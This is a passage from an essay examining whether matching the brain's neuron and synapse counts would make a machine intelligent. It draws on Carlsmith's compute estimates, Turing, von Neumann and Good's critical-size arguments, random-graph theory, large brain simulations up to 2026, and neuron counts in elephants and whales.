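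The figure of 100 signals a second is the weakest part of this calculation. Pulses use energy, and by one estimate Carlsmith cites, if neurons averaged just 1.8 pulses a second each, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, settled on an average of 0.1 to 1. At that rate, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 signals a second. In the simplest model, each signal needs one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and the way a signal rises and fades. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

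Carlsmith compared this with three other methods. One applied Moravec's approach to the visual cortex as well as the retina. Carlsmith asked what share of the visual cortex does the same work as an image-recognition network, and scaled up from the computing the network needs. His estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he called the percentages he had to assume "very made-up".

Another method used Landauer's principle, the rule in physics that erasing a bit of information always gives off a minimum amount of heat. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. The brain may not erase information as computers do, so this isn't a strict limit on what it would take to match the brain. Several of the experts still expected the true requirement to be much lower.

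The last method compared how fast information moves around the brain and around a graphics chip. It pointed to 10^14 or less, but Carlsmith had not checked the figures behind it.

Overall, he thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. In both cases he assumed that someone has the right software, which he said "may be very hard to create". Both figures are estimates of what would be enough, and a cleverly designed machine might need much less.

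Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a far higher estimate for the brain itself, 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They were unsure how far this applied to machines, and gave an 80% chance that an AI able to do most human work would need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much.

### What one neuron can do

Totals as high as 10^21 become plausible if a single neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Carlsmith discusses at length a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and recorded how it responded. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire, millisecond by millisecond.

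Matching the model cell well required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage already in the dendrite. When the researchers removed that effect from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

If every neuron needs about 900 artificial ones, a network with 86 billion artificial neurons has roughly a thousandth of what it needs to match the brain. The cost in computing is higher still. Carlsmith compared what it would take to run 100 billion neurons at different levels of detail, leaving out the separate cost of the synapses:

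| How each neuron is modelled | Operations a second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| A simple artificial unit, updated 100 times a second | 10^13 |
| A simplified model of how neurons fire, updated 1,000 times a second | 10^15 |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, updated 10,000 times a second | 10^17 |
| The seven-layer network | 10^21 |

The last row is open to doubt. The network imitated another computer model, and nobody knows how closely that model resembles a living cell, because researchers can't yet record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Predicting every pulse to the millisecond may also be more than the brain requires. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a different model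 neuron, compared with 82% for a one-layer network.

Even if the large network is necessary for prediction, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a more direct test, teaching a single cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that neurons are more powerful than the simple models allow. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

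### How much of the detail matters

Bostrom thought it a good bet that a builder could replace neurons with "simple standardized elements", since networks with many different kinds of unit seem capable of intelligent behaviour. Some of the biological detail is also cheap to include. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, and that adding each one costs one operation and applying a threshold costs ten. The total is 1,010. Now give it ten dendrites, each of which adds up 100 of the inputs and applies a threshold of its own before passing the result on:

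10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

In Carlsmith's example, the unit can now do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. But that figure counts every input at every step, whereas his main estimate counts a synapse only when a pulse arrives. If a neuron had hundreds of such branches and a machine had to recalculate them every millisecond, the computation needed could rise a hundredfold or more.

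A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produces the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm, so a copy would not have to get every strength right. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, and that most computer models fail to reproduce this.

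Some evidence also supports Good's suspicion that the brain uses many of its operations to cope with unreliable neurons. One study found that about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. Large groups of cells may be carrying the same signal so that it still gets through when some of them misfire. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer of them, though Carlsmith did not have time to work out how many.

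He also tried counting parts on a machine whose speed he knew, a graphics chip called the V100. It has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It performs about 10^14, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, or underestimate it if much of the computation happens inside the cell.

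## Why a critical size was expected

Even with an exact count of the brain's parts, a forecaster could not predict when machines will become intelligent without knowing how ability grows with size. If it grows steadily, a machine with a tenth of the brain's parts should already be fairly clever, and nothing special will happen when it reaches the full number. Good expected a more abrupt change at a critical size. He did not derive this, but he and others had several reasons for thinking that size might matter in this way.

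### Thresholds, and necessary and sufficient sizes

A threshold is a size at which a small increase takes a machine from hardly being able to perform a task to performing it well. When improvement is steady, every increase in size helps somewhat, and none helps much more than the others.

A size is necessary for an ability if no smaller machine has that ability, and sufficient if every machine of that size has it. Turing estimated in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica comes to two billion bits. A store of about that size is necessary to keep the whole text, but it is not sufficient, because a store of that size can be empty.

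Good's remark about usefulness implies that a machine must reach the critical size to be useful. The very short transition he expected requires more than sufficient size, because big machines would not suddenly be excellent if people then needed decades to work out how to connect them.

A machine's usefulness can also jump when its ability does not, because it could improve steadily for years and be worth very little until it overtook the people it was competing with. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

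### Turing's atomic pile

Turing brought up critical size in reply to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could do only what people told it to. Given an idea, such a machine would respond and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared it to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, below critical size. A neutron entering such a pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

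Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that they produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea they are given. He thought a few were "supercritical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He considered animals' minds definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Mathematicians call this kind of chain a branching process, and Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, gives the formulas. Suppose each idea leads to c further ideas on average. If c is below one, the average chain, counting the first idea, contains

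1 / (1 − c) ideas

The average chain has two ideas when c is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When c is above one, some chains never end. In the version Spencer analyses, about 31% of chains go on for ever when c is 1.2.

So there is a real threshold, but it is in c, the number of ideas each idea produces. An atomic pile has to be large because a small one loses too many neutrons through its surface. Turing gave no comparable reason why a brain with more neurons should produce more ideas from each idea. His own example counts against size, since the people who produce theories have brains about as large as everyone else's. He did not consider the comparison a convincing argument, and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

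Turing's test was the imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He called the problem of building such a machine "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if playing the game well took more than a billion bits of storage, half his figure for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and he thought machines were probably fast enough already. He estimated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, could do the work in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

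### Von Neumann's minimum complexity

Von Neumann came closer to a theory of thresholds. In *Role of High Complication*, a lecture published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he compared the brain's ten billion neurons with the about 20,000 vacuum tubes in ENIAC, then the largest computer. He estimated that the nervous system had roughly a million times as many components as the big machines of the day. Each machine component was about 5,000 times as fast as a neuron, so the brain could do about 200 times as much in an hour.

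He thought this comparison was too favorable to the machines. What a system can do depends on the relations between its parts, and ten times as many parts can form about a hundred times as many pairs. He added that some things become possible only above a minimum level of complexity. But if each task has its own minimum, a growing machine will gain abilities one at a time, and its overall progress may look fairly steady.

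In the next lecture of the series, von Neumann concluded that there must be a "critical size" for automata, or self-operating machines, that build other automata. Those below this size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. He reached this conclusion by comparing machines with living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and it seems that any builder must be, because it has to contain a full description of its product as well as the equipment to carry the description out. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and they have become more complicated over the course of evolution. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds.

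He had explained how a machine could copy itself in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948. The machine floats in a reservoir of spare parts. One component, A, builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another, B, copies the instructions. A control unit, C, has A build the new machine, then has B copy the instructions, and finally inserts the copy and releases the new machine. If the instructions describe A, B and C together, the new machine is a complete copy that can also reproduce. The instructions can also describe an extra device for the machine to build. Changing that part of the instructions alters the device without stopping the machine from reproducing, much like a harmless mutation.

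All of this depends on how A, B and C work together. Several million parts arranged some other way would build nothing. Von Neumann wrote that growth above the critical size happens only if the process is "properly arranged", so reaching that size is necessary for growth but not sufficient.

Von Neumann's threshold was also the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, not for intelligence. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered mere self-copying trivial, since crystals can do it. In Good's forecast, the closest match is the later "explosion", when machines design better machines. The threshold gives little indication of how big the first useful mechanical brain would have to be.

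Von Neumann also saw that extra parts can make a machine worse. Suppose that a single failure anywhere would stop the brain. He assumed that each of ten billion neurons is active ten times a second for 60 years, or about two billion seconds:

10^10 × 10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 activations

To last that long, a neuron could fail only about once in 2 × 10^20 activations, and he doubted neurons were so reliable. Living things survive because they work around most of their errors. He thought an organism that had to find and correct every error would not run for a millisecond. Adding parts to an ordinary computer without giving it this ability makes it break down more often.

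In a note to his 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain could be too large to organise. He wrote that beyond a certain number of neurons it might become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too big. He found other explanations for the size of the human brain more acceptable, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy.

### From a lizard to Newton

Good argued from evolution that a lizard's intelligence would be the hard part, and that a baby's or a Newton's would then be mainly a matter of cost. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors have been human for only about a million of those years. This suggests that most of the difficult inventions came early and that the later steps used more of the same material. Good remarked that a lizard is handicapped by its small brain.

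In this argument, size becomes important only after someone has found a design that works. The argument also treats how long evolution took as a measure of difficulty, though Good called evolution wasteful and blind. The last step has the same weakness as Turing's comparison, because Newton did not differ from other people mainly in brain size.

Good also believed that a chimpanzee's cortex had almost as many neurons as a human's. If so, the critical size would have to lie in the narrow gap between the two, or something besides the number of neurons would have to explain the difference in intelligence. He wrote that removing part of a person's cortex may have little noticeable effect, although it tends to lower general intelligence, which fits gradual change better than a threshold.

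R. A. Fairthorne, in private comments that Good reported, warned that experiments with artificial neural nets may be very misleading when the nets have too few components. He compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-sized machine. If he was right, the mistakes of a machine like the Mark I Perceptron would be weak evidence about how a much bigger one would behave, and no machine that anyone could afford in the 1960s could have provided evidence for a critical size.

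### A random network of ten units

Good's most direct argument for size was that a large enough network with random wiring "will contain every network that will ever be required", as he wrote in his 1959 paper. A planned design might leave out a circuit that the machine later needs. An engineer could avoid this by connecting every unit to every other, but Good thought a random network would contain more variety for the same spending on connections. He noted that W. Ross Ashby, who wrote *Design for a Brain*, did not much care about the initial structure as long as many units communicated with one another.

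Ten units are enough to test the argument. Each can send a connection to any of the other nine, so there are 90 possible connections. If each connection can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, the number of possible wirings is

3^90 ≈ 9 × 10^42

A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^26 years to get through them all.

A circuit that fires when exactly one of two inputs is on needs more than one unit. Five are enough, including the inputs, A and B. A excites C and inhibits D, while B excites D and inhibits C. Both C and D excite E, the output. C, D and E each fire when they receive more excitation than inhibition. If only A is on, C fires and sets off E, and if only B is on, D does the same. If both are on, excitation and inhibition cancel at C and D, so E stays silent.

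The circuit has six connections. If excitatory, inhibitory and absent connections are equally likely, any five units in given roles will have all six with a probability of (1/3)^6, or 1 in 729. There are 15,120 different ways to place the circuit among ten units, so the average random network contains

15,120 / 729 ≈ 21 copies

Good's claim holds for this circuit even in a network of only ten units.

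But hardly any of those copies will work. C, D and E can receive 27 connections in total, and the circuit uses only six. Signals arriving on any of the other 21 may interfere. A clean copy needs all 27 to be right, which has a probability of 1 in 3^27 at each of the 15,120 places, so a random network has about one chance in 500 million of containing one. The odds of finding a circuit that does the job are better than that, because some stray connections are harmless and other circuits can produce the same output. But a user can't tell from the wiring which units to connect to the inputs and the output.

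Von Neumann had discussed a similar gap between a solution in principle and a usable one. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that for any behaviour people can describe completely and unambiguously, some finite network of idealised neurons can produce it. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann said that a network designed this way to do everything the nervous system does would probably be much larger than the brain, and might not even fit into the physical universe.

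### How a random network joins up

Good also compared a cell assembly to a gel. In Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a large group of neurons that keep one another active for up to about half a second, and it usually corresponds to a single element of conscious thought. A gel forms during polymerization, when small molecules link into bigger ones until, at a certain point, many of them join into a single molecule so large that chemists often treat it as infinite. Other fairly large molecules remain beside it, and Good likened these to subassemblies, the smaller groups of neurons that stay active after an assembly breaks up. He used the analogy to make subassemblies plausible, and he called it imperfect because the brain is much more dynamic. Although he didn't offer it as proof that brains have a critical size, it suggests how a few more connections could turn many small groups into one big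 one.

Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, worked out when a large connected group forms in a simple model. The model starts with many separate points and adds connections between pairs chosen at random. While the points average fewer than one connection each, every connected group is tiny. Soon after the average passes one, a single group contains a large share of all the points. Spencer reports a computer run with a million points in which the largest group had 168 points at 400,000 connections, an average of 0.8 per point, and 309,433 points at 600,000 connections, an average of 1.2.

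The reason is the same as in Turing's pile. Start from one point, move to its neighbours, and then move to theirs. If each point leads to less than one new point on average, the trail soon ends. If each leads to more than one, some trails continue until they start running out of new points. These long trails all end up in the same group, because two very large groups cannot stay separate for long. If each contained a tenth of the points, every new connection would have about a 2% chance of joining them. When the average number of connections per point is c, the large group's share of the points, y, satisfies

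1 − y = e^(−cy)

For c = 1.2 this gives 31%, close to the result of Spencer's run, and for c = 2 it gives 80%.

The transition depends on the average number of connections per point, so adding points without raising that average does not bring the transition closer. A thousand points with an average of ten random connections each will nearly always form a single group. The Mark I had up to 30 wires to each association unit, well above the average of one at which the transition occurs, and it still confused other letters with an X. If being connected were enough for intelligence, machines far smaller than a brain would already have been intelligent.

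Being connected means only that there is a path between any two points in the group. In the ten-unit example, all ten units almost certainly belong to one group whether or not they contain a working circuit. Synapses also carry signals in one direction, unlike the connections in this model.

Erdős and Rényi found that particular patterns of connections have separate thresholds, which complicates Good's claim that a large enough random network contains everything. The probability that a pattern appears approaches zero when the number of connections is far below its threshold and one when the number is far above it. Among n points, the threshold for a group of four that are all connected to one another is about n^(4/3) connections. If each point keeps the same average number of connections, the total rises only in proportion to n, so it grows more slowly than the threshold. A random network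 of a million points with 5,000 connections each contains about 650 million of these groups, while one of ten billion points with the same number of connections each contains only six or seven. This is less of a problem for Good's networks, which were random only locally, because neighbouring units can stay densely connected however large the whole network becomes.

Too much excitation does harm. Peter Milner, a student of Hebb, pointed out that if neurons could only excite one another, an assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex, and eventually there could be only one assembly. Good therefore accepted that a machine needs inhibition, and he estimated how much. Suppose that one active inhibitory synapse is enough to silence a neuron, and that a fifteenth of the neurons are active at any time. If each neuron has 31 inhibitory synapses, the chance that none of them is active is

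(14/15)^31 ≈ 12%

This leaves enough neurons free to fire. With 60 inhibitory synapses each, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the network cannot keep a fifteenth of its neurons active. Good doubted that a growing brain could reach a suitable number of these synapses without feedback to control it. The calculation does not depend on the total number of neurons, so making the network bigger would not correct an unsuitable number of inhibitory synapses per neuron.

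Another of Good's calculations suggests that ability rises slowly with size. He guessed that each assembly uses about a thirtieth of the cortex and that the brain associates ideas through the neurons their assemblies share. Two unrelated assemblies would share a thirtieth of a thirtieth of the cortex, and each further assembly would divide the overlap by thirty again. In a cortex of five billion neurons, six assemblies would still have about seven neurons in common, but seven would have less than one. By the same arithmetic, a cortex of a million neurons could link four assemblies. Making the cortex 5,000 times as large would therefore let it link two more ideas in this way, with no sudden jump at any particular size.

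### Learning as the way to select a circuit

Good expected a random network to become intelligent through learning, not as soon as someone switched it on. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He got from the biologist J. Z. Young the idea that young brains are more random and therefore more flexible, and that learning gradually "uses up randomness". On this view, a large random network provides the raw material from which reinforcement selects.

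This greatly reduces the search. A typical tangled copy of the ten-unit circuit has about 14 unwanted connections into C, D and E, so if each correction removed one, a trainer would need about 14 corrections instead of having to try 9 × 10^42 wirings. But the trainer has to know which connections to change, and cannot tell from a wrong answer at E whether the fault lies at C, D or E. The Mark I avoided this problem because its training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs, and left the random wiring behind them alone.

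Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Picking out one exact setting of the 27 connections in the example takes at least 43 signals of right or wrong. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 100 trillion signals to set each synapse to one of two strengths, but one signal a second for 60 years comes to only about two billion. Turing joked that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He wanted the teacher to have other channels too, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

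Good proposed letting the machine reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences. It could then learn without a teacher marking every response, but it would need some measure of which classifications are better. Good knew how to program such a measure for data that fall into neat clusters, but said that providing one for more general cases was not easy.

In 1965 Good wrote that machines "certainly need some design", but that money and complication could partly replace ingenuity. He suggested that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion might be just as good. He offered these figures as an illustration and did not calculate them. If they are roughly right, there is no single critical size, because the number of parts needed could vary ten-thousandfold with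 the quality of the design. Size may still be necessary, since a network must be large enough to hold the circuits that learning will select. But a forecaster also needs to know how good the learning rules will be when machines have as many parts as a brain, and in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train the inner connections of a large network.

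## Simulations and animal brains that reached the count

The forecast's third premise was that a machine with as many parts as a brain would need nothing else that is hard to supply. Nobody could test this in the 1960s. Since 2005, several teams have run networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain, and biologists have found animals that have more neurons than humans do.

### Networks of human size

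A brain simulation advances in steps, usually of between a tenth of a millisecond and a millisecond. At each step the program updates the voltage of every model neuron, finds those that have reached their threshold and sends their pulses to the neurons they connect to. Several of the largest runs use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is much like the artificial neuron of the 1960s with timing added. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses voltage between them and resets after it fires.

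All of the runs below were slower than a real brain, as far as their speeds are known.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing for each simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | about 12,000 |
| IBM, chip design, 2012 | about 530 billion | about 137 trillion | 1,542 |
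| Fudan University, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

A human brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, so the earliest of these networks was already near the top of the range.

Eugene Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished that run on 27 October 2005. According to his account, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, waves of activity also recorded in living brains, and groups of neurons switched between active and quiet states. Simulating one second took 50 days on 27 processors.

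The wiring followed the anatomy of a smaller model, for which Izhikevich and his colleague Gerald Edelman had used data from humans, cats and rats. But *large brain simulations* notes that the larger model had no plasticity, so its synapses could not change with experience. Simulating a ten-year childhood at the same speed would have taken 43 million years. Izhikevich did not think neuroscientists could learn much from one second of activity, but he wanted to find out what such a simulation would require.

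### IBM's cat and Markram's letter

IBM's cat-scale model had synapses that could learn. The abstract of Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), quoted in KurzweilAI's *The cat is out of the bag* (2009), lists "individual learning synapses" among the model's features. The team ran the model on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and based its connections on measurements of real cortex and thalamus. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier simulations and lists this one as 643 times slower than real time for every pulse per second that the average neuron fired. At the listed rate of 19.1 pulses a second, it ran about 12,000 times slower than real time.

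Discover's *IBM's billion neuron simulation can match a cat's brainpower* reported that the simulation had more brainpower than a cat, but the researchers had watched activity spread through the network after they stimulated it. The network's learning rule was of little use without something to learn, such as how to control a body or catch prey.

Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, was furious and called the announcement a hoax in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He wrote that IBM's neurons were mere points, with no branches and only trivial synapses, and that the model did not come close to the complexity of an ant's brain. His own project was simulating a single column of rat cortex down to the ion channels in its cells.

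Markram disputed the first premise, that a simple unit can stand in for a neuron. He may have been right, but IBM's result can't settle the question, because the model also lacked a cat's exact wiring and experience. He also didn't think detail alone would be enough. In Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he said that even a finished model would have to be taught to sense, act and make decisions. He expected the teaching to happen in virtual worlds and to be slow even on a computer that could do a billion billion calculations a second.

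### Half a trillion neurons on a chip that did not exist yet

IBM's 2012 run had about six times as many neurons as a human brain. The company was designing a chip made of small "neurosynaptic cores", and it used the Sequoia supercomputer to simulate 2.084 billion of them. Each core has 256 neurons and a grid of 256 × 256 possible connections, so the totals are

2.084 billion × 256 ≈ 530 billion neurons

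2.084 billion × 65,536 ≈ 137 trillion synapses

Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) put the number of neurons at only 10 billion, which was apparently the goal of the American military programme that paid for the work. According to the article, IBM's researchers said they had simulated a new kind of computer and had not built a realistic brain.

The run showed that the design could be scaled up. The chip, TrueNorth, came out in 2014 with 4,096 cores and about a million neurons. Its designers found suitable connections beforehand by training on ordinary computers. The chip could then identify people, cyclists and cars in video using less than a tenth of a watt. The simulation was half a million times as large, but IBM did not report that it could recognise anything.

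Other brain-like hardware has grown since then. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Western Sydney University designed DeepSouth to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 signals reaching the brain's synapses each second. Such machines avoid much of the delay that slows simulations on ordinary supercomputers, but people still have to specify how the neurons connect.

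### A model of one man's brain

The Fudan University team in Shanghai tried harder than its predecessors to copy a particular brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The team used scans to divide his brain into thousands of small cubes. The volume of grey matter in each cube determined how many neurons the model put there, and a scan of the brain's fibres determined how likely neurons in one cube were to connect to those in another. The individual connections were random within those probabilities.

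The model is a rough copy of a brain. The fibre scan can't show which way signals travel. The average cortical neuron in the model had 1,000 incoming synapses, though a real one may have as many as 10,000. The team also left out the changes in synaptic strength that come with learning.

The researchers adjusted the model's synaptic strengths until its simulated blood-flow signals followed those from resting scans of the man whose brain it copied. The simulated and real signals then had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match, but this is less impressive because the team had fitted the model to the same scans. They did the fitting on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses for each. The full-size version used the same settings and had 430 times as many neurons, but its signals were very similar. The extra neurons may have made a difference that the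 scans could not show, because the signal from each cube of cortex averages over about 800,000 neurons.

The team then tested the model on a task. One author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each was on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers worked out from his brain scans what input his visual cortex must have had, fed that into the model instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. In the visual area that received this input, the simulated signals matched the real ones almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the whole brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem.

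Finally, they trained a separate formula to link the man's real brain activity to his ratings, and applied it to the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, accounting for about a third of the variation. The simulated activity had therefore retained some information about how he felt. But that information came from his own brain, and the formula produced the ratings. The result falls short of the working definition of understanding, since nothing in this experiment required the network to know anything about pictures.

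### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and several Italian institutions prepared to simulate the human cortex on JUPITER, one of Europe's fastest supercomputers. The largest run reported in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, connected at random. The figure of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses is an estimate of what JUPITER could hold. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* nevertheless stated that the team had already demonstrated a network the size of the human cortex.

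Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". R. A. Fairthorne had warned Good of a similar scale effect in the 1960s. This effect is a good reason to run big simulations, but it doesn't mean that thinking will be one of the things large networks can do. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told the magazine that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

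Another team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex in detail, giving each of its 9 million neurons its own branches and electrical properties. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, the Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the biological data, and the model is meant for studying how seizures and diseases such as Alzheimer's spread. It meets more of Markram's objection than IBM's cat simulation did. It still does not behave like a mouse, but its makers did not intend it to.

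The largest recent run came in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine was still the fastest in the world that November (The Vanguard USA, *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize*, 2026). The simulation used 11.2 million processor cores and sustained about 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, 24 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

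CerebroSim therefore reached the matching count in neurons and in operations per second, and the low end of the range for synapses. On the strict version of the forecast, it should have been intelligent, but it produced only patterns of firing. In one condition the neurons fired steadily, as in a healthy brain, and in the other they fired in irregular clusters, as in epilepsy. Feng and colleagues illustrated the difference with 5,638 neurons from an area of cortex that handles touch. They hope the model will help researchers study brain disorders and test treatments.

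### What a random network leaves out

CerebroSim's wiring was also based on brain scans, which again determined only how strongly one small region connects to another. Within those limits, a random-number generator chose each neuron's targets and the strength of each synapse. The strengths then stayed fixed. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought too little was known about how synapses change across the whole brain.

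Some arithmetic shows how little of a real brain this captures. The model has 19,968 regions, so a table of the connections between every pair has

19,968 × 19,968 ≈ 400 million entries

At four bytes per entry, the table takes up 1.6 gigabytes. By Bartol and colleagues' estimate, 100 trillion real synapses would hold about 59 terabytes, or 37,000 times as much. The simulation uses random numbers in place of the missing information, which would include everything a person has learned if memory is mainly in the synapses.

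Large simulations often use this randomness to save memory. A computer can generate the same "random" numbers again whenever it starts from the same seed. CerebroSim therefore rebuilds a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them, which helped to cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain. Izhikevich had also regenerated his connections at every step, because his 27 processors had far too little memory to store them. But the method works only for synapses that never change. Once learning changes a synapse, the seed no longer reproduces it, and the computer has to store it.

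Speed is also an obstacle to education. Even at the Fudan model's best speed, 65 times slower than real time, ten years of experience would take 650 years. Much of the delay comes from moving pulses between processors. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues estimated that a message of that size, sent on its own, would use only about 4.4% of a network link's capacity, so they had to bundle messages together.

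These runs refute the idea that a machine becomes intelligent simply by having enough parts. They are consistent with Good's view, because he expected the random network to need educating before it was any use. Nobody has given a simulation of this size a brain's actual wiring or anything like a childhood. The philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect simulation would not understand anything, but these networks fall short because they lack that wiring and experience.

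### Elephants and whales

Animal brains have the connections and have also learned from experience. In 1965 Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" The exclamation mark suggests he was joking, but anyone who thought the number of neurons was enough would have had to take the idea seriously.

The elephant is the clearest case. In 2014 the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved half the brain of an African elephant and estimated that the whole brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Elephants are clever and have long memories, but they do not outthink people. About 251 billion of the neurons, or 97.5%, were in the cerebellum, perhaps because a trunk is so hard to control. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as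 many as a human's, although it weighed twice as much.

Also in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues examined samples of long-finned pilot whale brains under the microscope and estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That was almost twice the human figure from similar methods. If they were right, having more cortical neurons than a person isn't enough for human intelligence either, so it is harder to defend the forecast by counting only the cortex.

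Herculano-Houzel doubts the whale figure. Whales are related to hoofed animals such as pigs and giraffes, whose cortices have few neurons for their size, so she expects a whale's cortex to have far fewer neurons than a human's. Her doubt rests partly on extrapolation from other animals, whereas Mortensen's team studied whales. The two groups also used different methods, so the question is still open.

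She argues more broadly that counts do track ability if people count the right cells. Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because in many groups of mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, while primate neurons stay small. A capybara and a rhesus monkey have brains of similar weight, about 80 grams, but the monkey has 6.4 billion neurons and the capybara 1.6 billion. Some birds have even more neurons per gram. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams, yet the part that corresponds to the cortex has slightly more neurons than a rhesus monkey's cortex, which fits with how well parrots do on problem-solving tests.

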